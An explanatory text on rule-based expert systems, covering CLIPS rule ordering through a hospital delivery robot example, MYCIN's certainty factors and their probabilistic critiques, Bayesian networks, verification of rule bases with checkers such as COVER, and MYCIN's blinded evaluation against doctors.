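The programmer selects a strategy for ordering rules of equal salience. Under *depth*, the default, CLIPS puts newly matched rules above older ones, while under *breadth* it puts them below. In an example from *Defrule Construct*, the CLIPS manual's chapter on rules, fact A makes rules 1 and 2 match, and fact B, which arrives later, makes rules 3 and 4 match. Rules 3 and 4 come first under depth, and rules 1 and 2 come first under breadth.

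Neither strategy settles whether rule 1 comes before rule 2, because the same fact activated both. CLIPS then orders them arbitrarily, and its developers warn programmers not to depend on the result. They add that "arbitrarily" does not mean "randomly". The order may depend on how the rules are arranged in the file and on the internal workings of that version of CLIPS. The problem is easy to miss because a program can produce the same order in a thousand tests and a different one after an upgrade. Red Hat, which sells a different rule engine to businesses, also describes the order of rules with the same priority value as arbitrary.

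The CLIPS developers therefore recommend that if two rules in the same group have equal salience and can match at the same time, the order in which they fire should not matter. They give an example of two rules that break this convention. One adds fact B whenever fact A is present. The other deletes A and adds C when A and D are both present. Working memory starts with A and D. If the rule that adds B fires first, working memory ends up with B, C and D. If the other rule fires first, it deletes A before B can be added, so only C and D remain.

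CLIPS also has a random strategy, which helps testers find pairs of rules whose order matters. It shuffles rules of equal salience, so if the program behaves differently between runs, the order matters somewhere. A tester who records the random seed can repeat a run that went wrong. A few good runs do not prove that the program has no such fault.

A designer could instead write the conditions so that only one rule can match at a time. *Adding Details*, another chapter of the CLIPS User's Guide, treats success at this as a sign that the designer should have written an ordinary sequential program. That is a fair point about a large system like XCON, and it may be good advice for a robot with five rules, because anyone can read the order of steps in an ordinary program that checks for obstacles before running the motors.

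### The robot that starts too soon

The delivery robot breaks the convention. Suppose all five rules have the same salience, and someone switches the robot on with an obstacle 0.8 m away, a delivery pending and a full battery. D1 matches because the obstacle is nearer than 1 m. D3 matches because a delivery is pending and working memory contains no hazard. The other three rules don't match.

| Cycle | If D1 fires first | If D3 fires first |
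|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 records the hazard, and D3 no longer matches | D3 starts the motors |
| 2 | D2 keeps the robot still | D1 records the hazard |
| 3 | nothing matches | D2 stops the robot |

Each rule reads sensibly on its own. A nurse who reviews D3 will probably take "no hazard is recorded" to mean that the way is clear. To the engine it means only that working memory contains no hazard, which is also true when D1 has not yet had its turn. (It is true as well when the distance sensor has failed and sends nothing.)

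Which rule fires first depends on details outside the rules. If both readings arrive before the first cycle, CLIPS behaves as follows.

| Order of arrival | Depth strategy | Breadth strategy |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle, then delivery | D3 first, robot drives | D1 first, robot stays |
| delivery, then obstacle | D1 first, robot stays | D3 first, robot drives |

Changing the strategy therefore only changes which order of arrival is dangerous. *CLIPS Tutorial 5* gives a harmless example, in which one rule outputs an insult about smokers and another outputs a worried remark about thin people. When the rules have equal salience, the order of the remarks depends only on the order in which the facts were created. A robot can pass all its tests and then fail when a programmer rearranges the code that loads the readings.

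The amount of harm depends on what "drive" does. If D3 only switches on the motors, and the next two cycles take a few milliseconds, the robot barely moves. But if "drive" is a single command that finishes only when the robot reaches the next junction, the robot will hit the hazard before D1 can record it, because the engine completes a rule's actions before it starts another cycle. The motor command should therefore start the movement and finish immediately, however the designer handles the order of the rules.

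MYCIN's engine would avoid this error because, before testing whether a hazard was recorded, it would look for every rule that could record one, find D1 and try it. In a forward-chaining system, the designer has to make sure such rules are tried before the test.

### Priorities or separate phases

The simplest repair is to give D1 a salience of 100 and leave the other rules at zero. D1 then fires before D3 regardless of the strategy or the order of arrival. Once D1 has recorded the hazard, D2 replaces D3 on the agenda.

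This repair is fragile when the rules change. Recording hazards separately was supposed to let an engineer add a wet-floor sensor with one new rule and no other changes. Now the engineer must also remember to give that rule a high salience. If its salience stays at zero, the same as D3's, D3 may fire first and send the robot across the wet floor. The CLIPS manual suggests naming the priority level and defining it in one place, which makes this mistake less likely. The manual also cautions against using many levels, because dozens of salience values are as hard to untangle as an implicit order. Even a complex program rarely needs more than ten levels.

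The other repair is to finish all assessment before any action. In CLIPS, the designer would put D1 and the wet-floor rule in one *module* (a named group of rules) and D2 to D5 in another. CLIPS fires rules from one module at a time and moves to the next only when no rule in the current one is waiting to fire. If it begins with the assessment module, D3 cannot fire until every applicable rule that might record a hazard has fired. An engineer who adds a rule still has to choose a module, but that is easier than choosing a number. The wet-floor rule, for example, clearly belongs with assessment because it records a fact and does not move the robot.

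Separate phases can delay the response to new input. If a visitor steps in front of the robot while the engine is working through the action module, the new reading makes D1 match, but D1 is in the other module and cannot fire until no action rules are left to fire. With priorities, D1 would fire in the next cycle. Setting the CLIPS option *auto-focus* for the assessment rules removes the delay by switching to a rule's module as soon as the rule matches. Separate modules with this option are probably the better repair for the robot, because they keep working when new rules are added and still respond quickly. The option would make little difference for a system that reads all its inputs once and then gives advice.

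Neither repair gets the robot moving again. D1 adds a hazard to working memory, and none of the five rules deletes it. When the visitor walks away, D3 still doesn't match, and after a minute D5 makes the robot reverse away from an empty corridor.

CLIPS can solve this by tying a conclusion to the facts behind it. If the author marks D1's distance condition as *logical*, CLIPS deletes the hazard when the reading that produced it disappears. If the wet-floor rule has the same mark and supports the same hazard, the hazard stays until the floor is dry too. But if any other part of the program records the hazard without the mark, CLIPS treats it as unconditional and keeps it.

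This makes the firing order matter throughout the run, not only at the start. CLIPS changes a reading by deleting the old fact and adding a new one. Each time the distance changes, say from 0.80 m to 0.79 m, the hazard fact briefly disappears and D3 matches again. Under the breadth strategy and with equal salience, D3 would then fire before D1, and the robot would lurch towards the visitor. With either repair, D1 restores the hazard fact before D3 can fire.

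### Explaining a decision from the record

CLIPS can print a line whenever a fact enters working memory and whenever a rule fires. For the repaired robot, the record would look roughly like this.

```
==> f-1 (distance 0.8)
==> f-2 (delivery pending)
FIRE 1 D1: f-1
==> f-3 (hazard)
FIRE 2 D2: f-3
```

Each FIRE line lists the rule and the facts that satisfied it, so a program can build an explanation by following the record backwards. The robot stopped because D2 fired on fact 3, the hazard. Fact 3 came from D1, which fired on fact 1, an obstacle at 0.8 m. In English, the explanation is: "I stopped because there was a hazard. There was a hazard because an obstacle was 0.8 m away, and the limit is 1 m."

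Designers choose how far back an explanation goes. MYCIN's RULE command displays only the rule the program is working on. Shortliffe points out that this cannot explain why the program needed that rule's conclusion. For that, the doctor needs the WHY command, which works through the whole chain of rules. A robot's engineers also need the whole chain, usually some time after the event. CLIPS can save the record to a file, though the CLIPS User's Guide notes that this slows the program somewhat.

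The explanation is accurate about what the engine did, but it can still mislead. Here are the rule firings from the run in which the robot started too soon.

```
FIRE 1 D3: f-2,
FIRE 2 D1: f-1
FIRE 3 D2: f-3
```

In the manual's notation, the comma after f-2 marks a condition that something is absent, in this case the hazard. An explanation built from the first line would be "I started because a delivery was pending and no hazard was recorded." This is true, but it leaves out that the reading of 0.8 m was already in working memory and that D1 was waiting to fire. A manager who read this explanation after a collision might reasonably blame the sensor.

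CLIPS can also record every rule that joins or leaves the agenda. That record would show that D1 was waiting, but not why D3 went first, because that depended on the strategy and the order in which the readings arrived. The CLIPS User's Guide recommends writing all settings like the strategy into the program, since a system can become inefficient or even incorrect when run with different ones. Investigators would also need the original settings to reproduce the fault.

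A record of fired rules also does little to explain why something didn't happen. If a ward calls to ask where its medicines are, the rule that would explain the delay is D3, which hasn't fired and so isn't in the record. CLIPS has a separate command, `matches`, that lists which of a rule's conditions the current facts satisfy. For D3 it would show that the delivery condition holds and that the hazard is blocking the rule. But it checks only current facts, so an engineer who wants to know why the robot stood still at nine that morning has to reconstruct working memory from the saved record.

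The trace begins only when a reading enters working memory. If light reflected from a polished floor made the sensor read 0.8 m in an empty corridor, the trace would be identical to one for a real obstacle. To tell the two apart, somebody would need evidence from outside the rule system, such as a camera recording or a second sensor's readings.

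## Dealing with uncertain and missing inputs

The robot's engine treats a reading of 0.8 m as true as soon as it enters working memory, whether a visitor or a shiny floor caused it. MYCIN's developers could not treat medical evidence that way. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, their own account of the problem, reports that the doctors who supplied the rules kept saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The developers first planned to attach probabilities to the rules but ended up using certainty factors.

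The doctor can express doubt too, by typing a whole number from -10 to 10 after an answer. The program then divides this number by ten. In an example from Shortliffe, the doctor reports that an organism seems to grow in clumps (6), possibly in chains (3), and probably not in pairs (-8). A doctor who could only type "unknown" could not have reported any of this.

### How certainty factors combine

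Suppose MYCIN applies RULE037, which assigns an organism to the *Enterobacteriaceae* with a strength of 0.8, and its conditions hold to the following degrees.

| Condition | Certainty factor |
|---|---|
| identity not yet certain | 1 |
| gram stain negative | 0.9 |
| shape is rod | 1 |
| grows in oxygen | 0.7 |

MYCIN multiplies the rule's strength by the certainty of its weakest condition, so the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the certainty of any condition had been at or below the 0.2 threshold, the rule would have failed.

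Now a second rule supports the same family, and its contribution after the same multiplication is 0.4. Two supporting results a and b combine as

a + b(1 - a)

which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. The first rule left a gap of 0.44 below certainty, and the second closes 40% of it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1. Two results that both count against a conclusion combine in the same way, with minus signs.

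Evidence on both sides gave the group more trouble. The 1975 version of MYCIN kept one total for the evidence in favour (MB, the measure of belief) and another for the evidence against (MD, the measure of disbelief), then subtracted:

CF = MB - MD

If a third rule counts against the family at 0.5, the result is 0.736 - 0.5 = 0.236, just above the threshold. With this formula, one contrary rule could outweigh almost any amount of supporting evidence. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, which MYCIN treated as unknown. The group found that this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions.

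Bill van Melle replaced the subtraction. From about 1977, MYCIN and the other systems built on its engine combined a positive x and a negative y as

(x + y) / (1 - min(|x|, |y|))

Under this formula, the conclusion at 0.999 drops only to 0.995, and the RULE037 example comes to 0.236 / 0.5 = 0.472. The program also needed to store only one running number for each conclusion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

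Suppose somebody accidentally enters RULE037 a second time under another number. The copy raises the certainty factor to 0.56 + 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.806, which is more than the 0.736 reached with a second, different rule, even though the copy adds no evidence about the organism. In a system without certainty factors, the copy would do no harm because it would only repeat an existing conclusion.

A program can easily find exact copies, but noticing that two different rules depend on the same source is much harder. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an article from the early 1990s that went online much later, gives an example from news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths, and each report has its own rule. If all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, the formula still counts three reports where a sensible reader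 would count one.

Splitting an "or" into separate rules, the usual practice in MYCIN, causes a milder form of the same trouble. Suppose an expert thinks that any of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5. For a patient with all three findings, a single rule with an "or" gives the conclusion 0.5, because MYCIN uses the strongest alternative, but three separate rules give it 0.875.

Shortliffe advised rule authors in his thesis to put dependent evidence into a single rule, but they first had to recognise the dependence. In a memo of March 1976, Clancey tried three rules about whether to take an umbrella, each of which looked reasonable on its own. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counted 0.1 in favour, a cloudy sky counted another 0.1, and summer counted 0.9 against. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, MYCIN's formula gave -0.71. Clancey would have put rain at +0.5, because clouds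 are unusual in summer and he would take them more seriously then.

He wrote the memo during an argument about Victor Yu's rules for meningitis. Yu, a doctor on the project, had given many of them strengths between 0.05 and 0.2, so that small clinical signs would add up. For example, 22 rules of strength 0.1 together bring a conclusion to 0.90. Yu maintained that his signs were independent. Clancey didn't see how evidence too weak to make anything "known" could still be definite enough to grade as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

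### What the scheme assumes

The MYCIN group presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability. In 1976, J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, showed that much of the scheme was ordinary probability with some assumptions left unstated. Adams explains in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that MYCIN's formula for combining supporting evidence follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent, both in the whole population and among the people who have (or don't have) the disease.

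Such independence severely restricts the possible strengths. If a disease affects one patient in eleven and the first piece of evidence has a strength of 0.7, an independent second piece can have a strength of at most about 0.04 for the probabilities to stay consistent. An expert choosing strengths one rule at a time would not know about this limit, and MYCIN did not enforce it.

Adams also objected to ranking diagnoses by their certainty factors. The group had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

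CF = (P(h|e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80% to 90%, its certainty factor is 0.5. If it raises another from 20% to 80%, the factor is 0.75, so the less probable diagnosis ranks higher. This is because a certainty factor measures the change in belief, while a doctor choosing a treatment usually wants to know the resulting probability.

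David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found that the definition didn't even meet the group's own requirements. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman 2013, first published in 1986) gives an example in which a hypothesis starts at 40%, one piece of evidence counts 0.7 for it, and another counts 0.5 against it. The definition gives 41% if it is applied to the supporting evidence first and 76% if it is applied to the opposing evidence first.

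He then found a definition that works, based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For supporting evidence with a ratio λ, the certainty factor is 1 - 1/λ. A factor of 0.56 corresponds to a ratio of 2.27, and 0.4 to a ratio of 1.67. Multiplying the ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires for independent evidence, gives 3.79, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.736. Van Melle's formula for opposing evidence also follows exactly from this definition.

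The arithmetic is sound only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. With more than two possible answers this is almost never the case, and MYCIN had dozens of organisms to choose between. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from clues such as its speed and size. Even if these are unrelated within each type of aircraft, they are related among all the aircraft that are *not* a particular airliner, since a very fast one is probably a fighter and therefore small.

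The designers conceded most of this. In January 1976, before Adams's paper came out, Shortliffe had written an internal memo that made several of the same points and outlined five other schemes. The group never built the one he favoured, which needed the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence, because time was short and MYCIN was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more. Adams thought MYCIN avoided problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He doubted that its scheme would do as well in many other fields.

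In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact strengths of the rules mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every strength rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in three. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven.

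This is good evidence that the experts didn't need to worry about whether to choose 0.7 or 0.8. It is weaker evidence for the scheme as a whole, because the experiment changed the strengths but not the combining formula, so it could not reveal double counting. The group also attributed the stable treatments partly to medicine itself, where one drug often covers many organisms, which gives a margin for error that a robot misjudging an obstacle doesn't have.

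### What Bayesian networks changed

A *Bayesian network*, also called a belief network, is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. The author gives each node's probability under every combination of its direct causes. A missing arrow is a claim of independence, which the author has to make deliberately.

Heckerman illustrates the difference with a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes's neighbour Watson, a practical joker, phones to say that the alarm is ringing at Holmes's house. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, reports it too. Then the radio announces an earthquake, which can set off the alarm by itself. In the rule version, each of these reports raises belief that the alarm is ringing, and a ringing alarm is strong evidence (0.99) of a burglary. The table compares the results from the rules with those calculated from the probabilities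 in Heckerman's network.

| Evidence | Certainty factor for burglary | Probability of burglary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.01% |
| both calls | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| both calls and the earthquake report | 0.99 | 0.06% |

The 0.94 is less alarming than it looks, because it means only that the odds have risen about sixteenfold from a very low start. The last row is a more serious problem. The earthquake explains the ringing, so Holmes should worry less about burglars, but the rules make him worry more. Adding a rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against burglary doesn't help, because it would also lower his belief on days when nobody had phoned. The rule writer would need a separate rule for every combination of calls and news.

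The network also handles the Chernobyl reports, because all three depend on a single node for the interview. It lets doctors estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which they find easier than estimating how likely a patient with the symptom is to have the disease. The first figure stays fairly stable, while the second changes whenever the disease becomes more common.

Belief networks can need many probabilities. The alarm node, with two causes, needs four, and each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number, as in a decision table, unless the author finds a shortcut. The great attraction of rules was that a doctor could read one and correct it without thinking about its neighbours, and a network's probabilities don't allow this. Still, Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal designer, came to accept belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that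 the networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### When there is no reading at all

All these methods start from evidence the system already has. When a doctor answers "unknown", MYCIN ignores any rule that depends on the answer. It also has two tests for a negative. `NOTSAME` succeeds if there is no good evidence for something, while `THOUGHTNOT` succeeds only if there is evidence against it. For the robot's hazard, the two tests would behave as follows:

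| Certainty factor for a hazard | `NOTSAME` | `THOUGHTNOT` |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (obstacle measured) | fails | fails |
| 0 (nothing known) | succeeds | fails |
| -0.9 (path measured as clear) | succeeds | succeeds |

D3's condition "no hazard is recorded" works like `NOTSAME`. It relies on the *closed-world assumption*, under which a program treats a statement as false unless it has recorded it as true. This is reasonable for deliveries. If every order goes through the pharmacy's computer and none is listed, there is nothing to deliver. But the assumption fails for hazards, because nobody keeps a complete list of the things standing in a corridor.

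Suppose the cable to the distance sensor breaks overnight. No reading arrives in the morning, so D1 never matches and records no hazard. When a delivery comes in, D3 matches and the robot drives off with no working check for hazards. Running D1 before D3 stopped the robot from starting too soon in the earlier case, but it doesn't help here because D1 has no reading to match.

When a sensor fails during a trip, its last reading stays in working memory. If that reading was 3 m, working memory continues to show 3 m of clear floor while the robot approaches a bed. Deleting old readings can make matters worse with the original D3. If the sensor fails while the robot is standing in front of a visitor, deleting the 0.8 m reading also removes the hazard that depended on it, and D3 starts the motors.

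The repair is to make D3 ask for evidence that the way is clear:

- D3 (revised): If a delivery is pending, no hazard is recorded, and a measurement no more than 0.3 seconds old shows at least 1 m of clear path, drive.

The 0.3 seconds comes from the stopping distance. The robot needs 0.6 m to stop, so a limit of 1 m leaves 0.4 m to spare, which the robot covers in a third of a second at 1.2 m per second. Someone walking towards it would shorten the time further. A reading's age has to be counted from when it was measured, not from when it reached working memory. Otherwise, a message that spent two seconds in a queue will look fresh.

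Changing the condition isn't enough, because a rule that stops matching does not undo its earlier actions. If D3 has started the motors and the sensor then fails, the motors keep running. The drive command should expire when the measurement behind it becomes too old. Each new measurement is a new fact, so D3 can fire again and renew the command.

D4 and D5 need the same condition because they also move the robot. Otherwise, the revised D3 will hold the robot still when the sensor fails, and after sixty seconds D5 will reverse it down the corridor with nothing measuring the path behind it.

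A shorter time limit causes more needless stops. Suppose the sensor takes ten readings a second and one in a hundred is lost. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, the robot stops only when three readings in a row are lost, which would happen about once in 28 hours of driving. With a limit of 0.15 seconds, every lost reading would stop the robot, some 360 times an hour. The 28-hour figure is probably optimistic because it is calculated as if each loss were independent, and whatever disturbs one reading, such as a loose plug, is likely to disturb the next.

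A fresh reading can be wrong too. A frozen sensor may send "3 m" ten times a second with a new timestamp on each message. Counting those messages as separate pieces of evidence would repeat the Chernobyl mistake. Ten reports of a clear path, each with a certainty of 0.8, would combine to a certainty of 0.9999999. A second sensor of a different kind provides better evidence, as long as it doesn't share the first one's power supply or its inability to detect glass doors.

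### Forbidding on danger, permitting on safety

The original D3 lets the robot drive unless there is evidence of danger, while the revised D3 lets it drive only if there is evidence of safety. They behave the same when the sensor works, so the choice between them depends on what the robot should do when the evidence is missing.

Let p be the probability that the path is blocked when no reading is available, H the harm of driving into whatever blocks it, and S the cost of a needless stop. A system that drives without evidence expects to lose pH each time. A system that stops expects to lose (1 - p)S. Requiring evidence of safety is therefore better when

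pH > (1 - p)S

If the hospital considers a collision as bad as 10,000 needless stops, the robot should wait for a clear reading whenever the chance of an obstacle is more than about one in 10,000. In a busy corridor it is far higher than that. The missing reading may itself be a sign of trouble, because a blanket hanging from a bed can cover the sensor. (The calculation counts only the delay as the cost of stopping, and a stop can do harm of its own.)

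The same inequality can favour the other kind of rule, which forbids something only on evidence of danger. MYCIN's RULE145, for example, excludes five antibiotics if the patient has meningitis. When nobody has established whether the patient has meningitis, the rule does nothing and the five drugs stay available. A rule that required proof that the patient did not have meningitis would withhold the drugs from every patient still waiting for a test, some of whom could not safely wait. Withholding them was also less necessary because a doctor would look at MYCIN's recommendation anyway.

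A designer can make this choice separately for each danger. The wet-floor rule could reasonably still apply only when its sensor reports water, if wet floors are rare and the robot skids only a few centimetres on them. For people and beds, the rule should require a measurement showing that the way is clear. Even then, the measurement covers only what the sensor can detect. A distance sensor pointed straight ahead from the top of a staircase will report a clear path, and that reading will satisfy the revised D3.

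## Checking the rules before use and after every change

D4 and D5 also move the robot, so they needed the same condition that was added to D3. An engineer can reread five rules after every change, but not several hundred. Test cases help, though Suwa and colleagues point out that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules has no faults. Testing also requires a program that runs, and a new expert system may not run until its builders have entered much of the knowledge. For ONCOCIN, Suwa and colleagues wrote a checker that reads the rules directly.

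### Four kinds of fault

The checker looks for four faults, which the delivery robot can illustrate.

- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation and give contradictory results. If the battery is low and a hazard is recorded, D2 stops the robot and D4 sends it to the charger.
- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result, as when two engineers each enter D2.
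- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. A rule that stops the robot if a hazard is recorded and a delivery is pending adds nothing to D2.
- *Missing rule*: a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies it. None of the five rules moves the robot out of the way once it has finished a delivery.

In ONCOCIN, only a conflict between rules is certain to be a mistake. If two rules give different doses of a drug for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong or lacks a condition, because the system treats every value as certain. In MYCIN, a rule for an organism and a rule against it can both be right, because the system weighs them as evidence.

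The other faults may be harmless. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so a duplicate rule makes no difference until somebody corrects one copy but not the other. In a system that uses certainty factors, however, a duplicate counts the same evidence twice. An expert may write a stricter version of a rule on purpose, to add a little weight when the extra conditions hold. Many combinations of conditions need no rule because they never occur, such as a patient who is male and pregnant.

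A program cannot recognise these exceptions without medical knowledge, so the ONCOCIN checker shows its findings to an expert. False alarms can also be useful. The checker once proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense, and when the builders worked out why, they realised that several separate yes-or-no facts were really different values of one fact.

### ONCOCIN's table for one drug

The checker first sorts the rules into groups that set the same value in the same context, then draws up a decision table for each group. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's account, gives an example about the dose of Cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. Somebody had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the change had caused errors.

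The seven rules that set this dose test three things: whether the blood counts allow a full dose, which cycle of treatment this is, and how many cycles have passed since the patient had significant radiation. The last two can be any whole number, but 1 is the only number that appears in the rules, so the checker needs only two values for each, "1" and "other". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

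| | Counts allow full dose | First cycle | First cycle after radiation | Rule and dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80: 250 | |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67: both 250, reduced for the blood counts | redundant |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | |
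| C6 | no | no | yes | 600: as in C5; 69: as in C5, reduced for the blood counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing |

The conflict in C6 could harm a patient by allowing too high a dose. Suppose the previous dose was 200 and the patient's blood has not recovered from it, so the next dose should be reduced to three-quarters of that. Rule 600 gives 200 and Rule 69 gives 150, so the patient's dose depends on which rule the program tries first.

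Rule 76 applies whenever the counts allow a full dose, so it also matches in C1 and C5, where it gives a different dose from Rules 80 and 82. The checker reports no conflict there because Rule 76 is a default, so ONCOCIN tries it last. It tries definitions first, which is why Suwa and colleagues call them "initial rules". (A robot's initial rules are the whole set it starts with.)

C4 and C8 both concern patients whose counts are too low for a full dose and who are not in their first cycle after radiation. For each gap, the checker can print the missing rule in English with its conditions filled in and the dose left blank. If an expert agrees that the rule is needed, they only have to supply the dose.

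### Faults across several rules

Comparing rules within one table misses faults that involve a chain of rules or the way rules connect to the inputs. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program for the Lockheed Expert System that also looks for rules that lead back to themselves, conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that nothing uses. The program draws a chart of which rules depend on which others.

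Checking for conditions that nothing can satisfy takes little effort, and it would catch the fault that came with the robot's new camera. Before the robot left the workshop, a checker with a list of the words the new camera can send would report that "obstacle" in D1 was no longer on the list. Somebody has to update that list when the hospital changes the camera.

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran a checker called COVER on five real systems. One was DISPLAN, which the British health service used for planning patients' care. It contained these three rules, slightly reworded:

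1. If the patient is lucid, there is no problem with mental state.
2. If the patient is lucid, an assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
3. If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, there is no problem with that category.

The second and third rules together do everything the first one does. No two of them are duplicates, so comparing the rules in pairs does not reveal the redundancy. The builders had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments late and had not fully updated the older rules.

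Two other DISPLAN rules contradicted each other less obviously, because the conflict was visible only to someone who checked the list of home-assessment categories. One rule concluded that a homeless patient was not going home, and the other marked every category on the list as irrelevant for such a patient. "Going home" was on the list, so the program gave it two values, "no" and "irrelevant", when it could have only one.

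In a NASA fault-diagnosis program written in CLIPS, COVER also found a rule that could never fire. It required one control to be off and the gyro to be on, which could not both be true. It should have required the control to be on. The rule was meant to report a failure, so the mistake left the program unable to detect that failure, and a user would have seen no report.

All five systems had passed their developers' tests and been delivered to users. COVER still found faults in them, sometimes many, and these were often real errors. Five systems are too few to show how common such errors are in general, but the result shows that running test cases had not been enough to catch them.

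Some of COVER's warnings were of little use. In a fault-finding system at Bell Canada, it flagged two rules for similar patterns of warning lamps, one with an extra condition. The inference engine tried rules in the order they appeared, and the designer had put the stricter rule first, so the right one always fired. The warning still pointed to a risk, because no rule specified this order and a maintainer who swapped them would have broken the program. Many of COVER's reports of missing rules concerned situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing.

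Preece and Shinghal found that the simplest checks were the most useful. These checks looked for conditions that nothing can satisfy and for inputs or conclusions that nothing uses. They were quick, and what they found was usually an error.

### How much a checker can check

To test one case, the engine applies the rules and the tester looks at the result. This is fast, but the number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no input. At a thousand tests a second, testing every combination of 30 such inputs would take about twelve days, and testing every combination of 60 would take about 37 million years.

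A checker doesn't have to try every combination. It can start from a contradiction, such as "stop" and "drive", and work backwards through the rules to see which inputs would produce both. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths to trace as

b^d

where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions to a rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of twelve give 531,441.

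No known method avoids this growth in every case. Someone can take any logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns and write rules that contradict each other only when the inputs solve it. A method that quickly found the contradictions in any set of rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and decades of searching have not produced one. (Computer scientists call problems of this kind NP-complete.)

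Real rules are usually much easier to check than the worst case. On a workstation of the time, COVER's full check took minutes for four of the five systems and hours for the other. It was this fast because most chains were short. Preece and Shinghal suspect that short chains are the norm, though they call the evidence anecdotal. The robot's longest chain, from D1 to D2, has two rules.

It is harder to check whether a set of rules will ever stop firing. Suppose a rule says "if the count is n, replace it with n + 1". Each new count is a new fact, so refraction doesn't block the rule, and it fires forever. This case is easy to spot, but no checker can give the right answer for every set of rules in an unrestricted language.

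If rules can freely create and delete facts, no checker can correctly predict for every set of them whether it will eventually stop. This follows from an argument Alan Turing made about computer programs in 1936. Such rules can carry out any computation, so if a perfect checker existed, somebody could write it as rules. They could then add a few more rules that use the checker's prediction about the whole set and do the opposite. The set would run for ever if the checker predicted a stop, and stop if it predicted an endless run, so the checker would be wrong about this set.

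Designers can avoid the problem by restricting what the rules can do. If rules only add facts, and there are only 200 facts they could add, the engine must stop after at most 200 additions. The robot's assessment rules meet this condition because they only record hazards. Its action rules don't, and the robot is meant to keep operating. For those rules, the engine must finish responding to one set of readings before the next set arrives.

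### MYCIN's blinded trial

A set of rules can pass all these checks and still give bad advice, so the MYCIN group tested its program against doctors. In two early studies, specialists approved about 75% of the program's recommendations for blood infections. But they knew the advice came from a computer, and some seem to have judged it more harshly for that reason. One commented that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Nobody knew how often the specialists would have approved a good doctor's recommendations, either.

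*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the third study, which dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

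Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each prescriber received 80 judgements, eight for each of the ten cases.

| Prescriber | Judgements "acceptable" | Cases with majority approval | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
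| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The treating doctors also covered every organism, but by prescribing more drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, and in the three cases where it did not win a majority of the evaluators, it had chosen penicillin alone. For one of these patients, four evaluators had also prescribed penicillin alone, while four others wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

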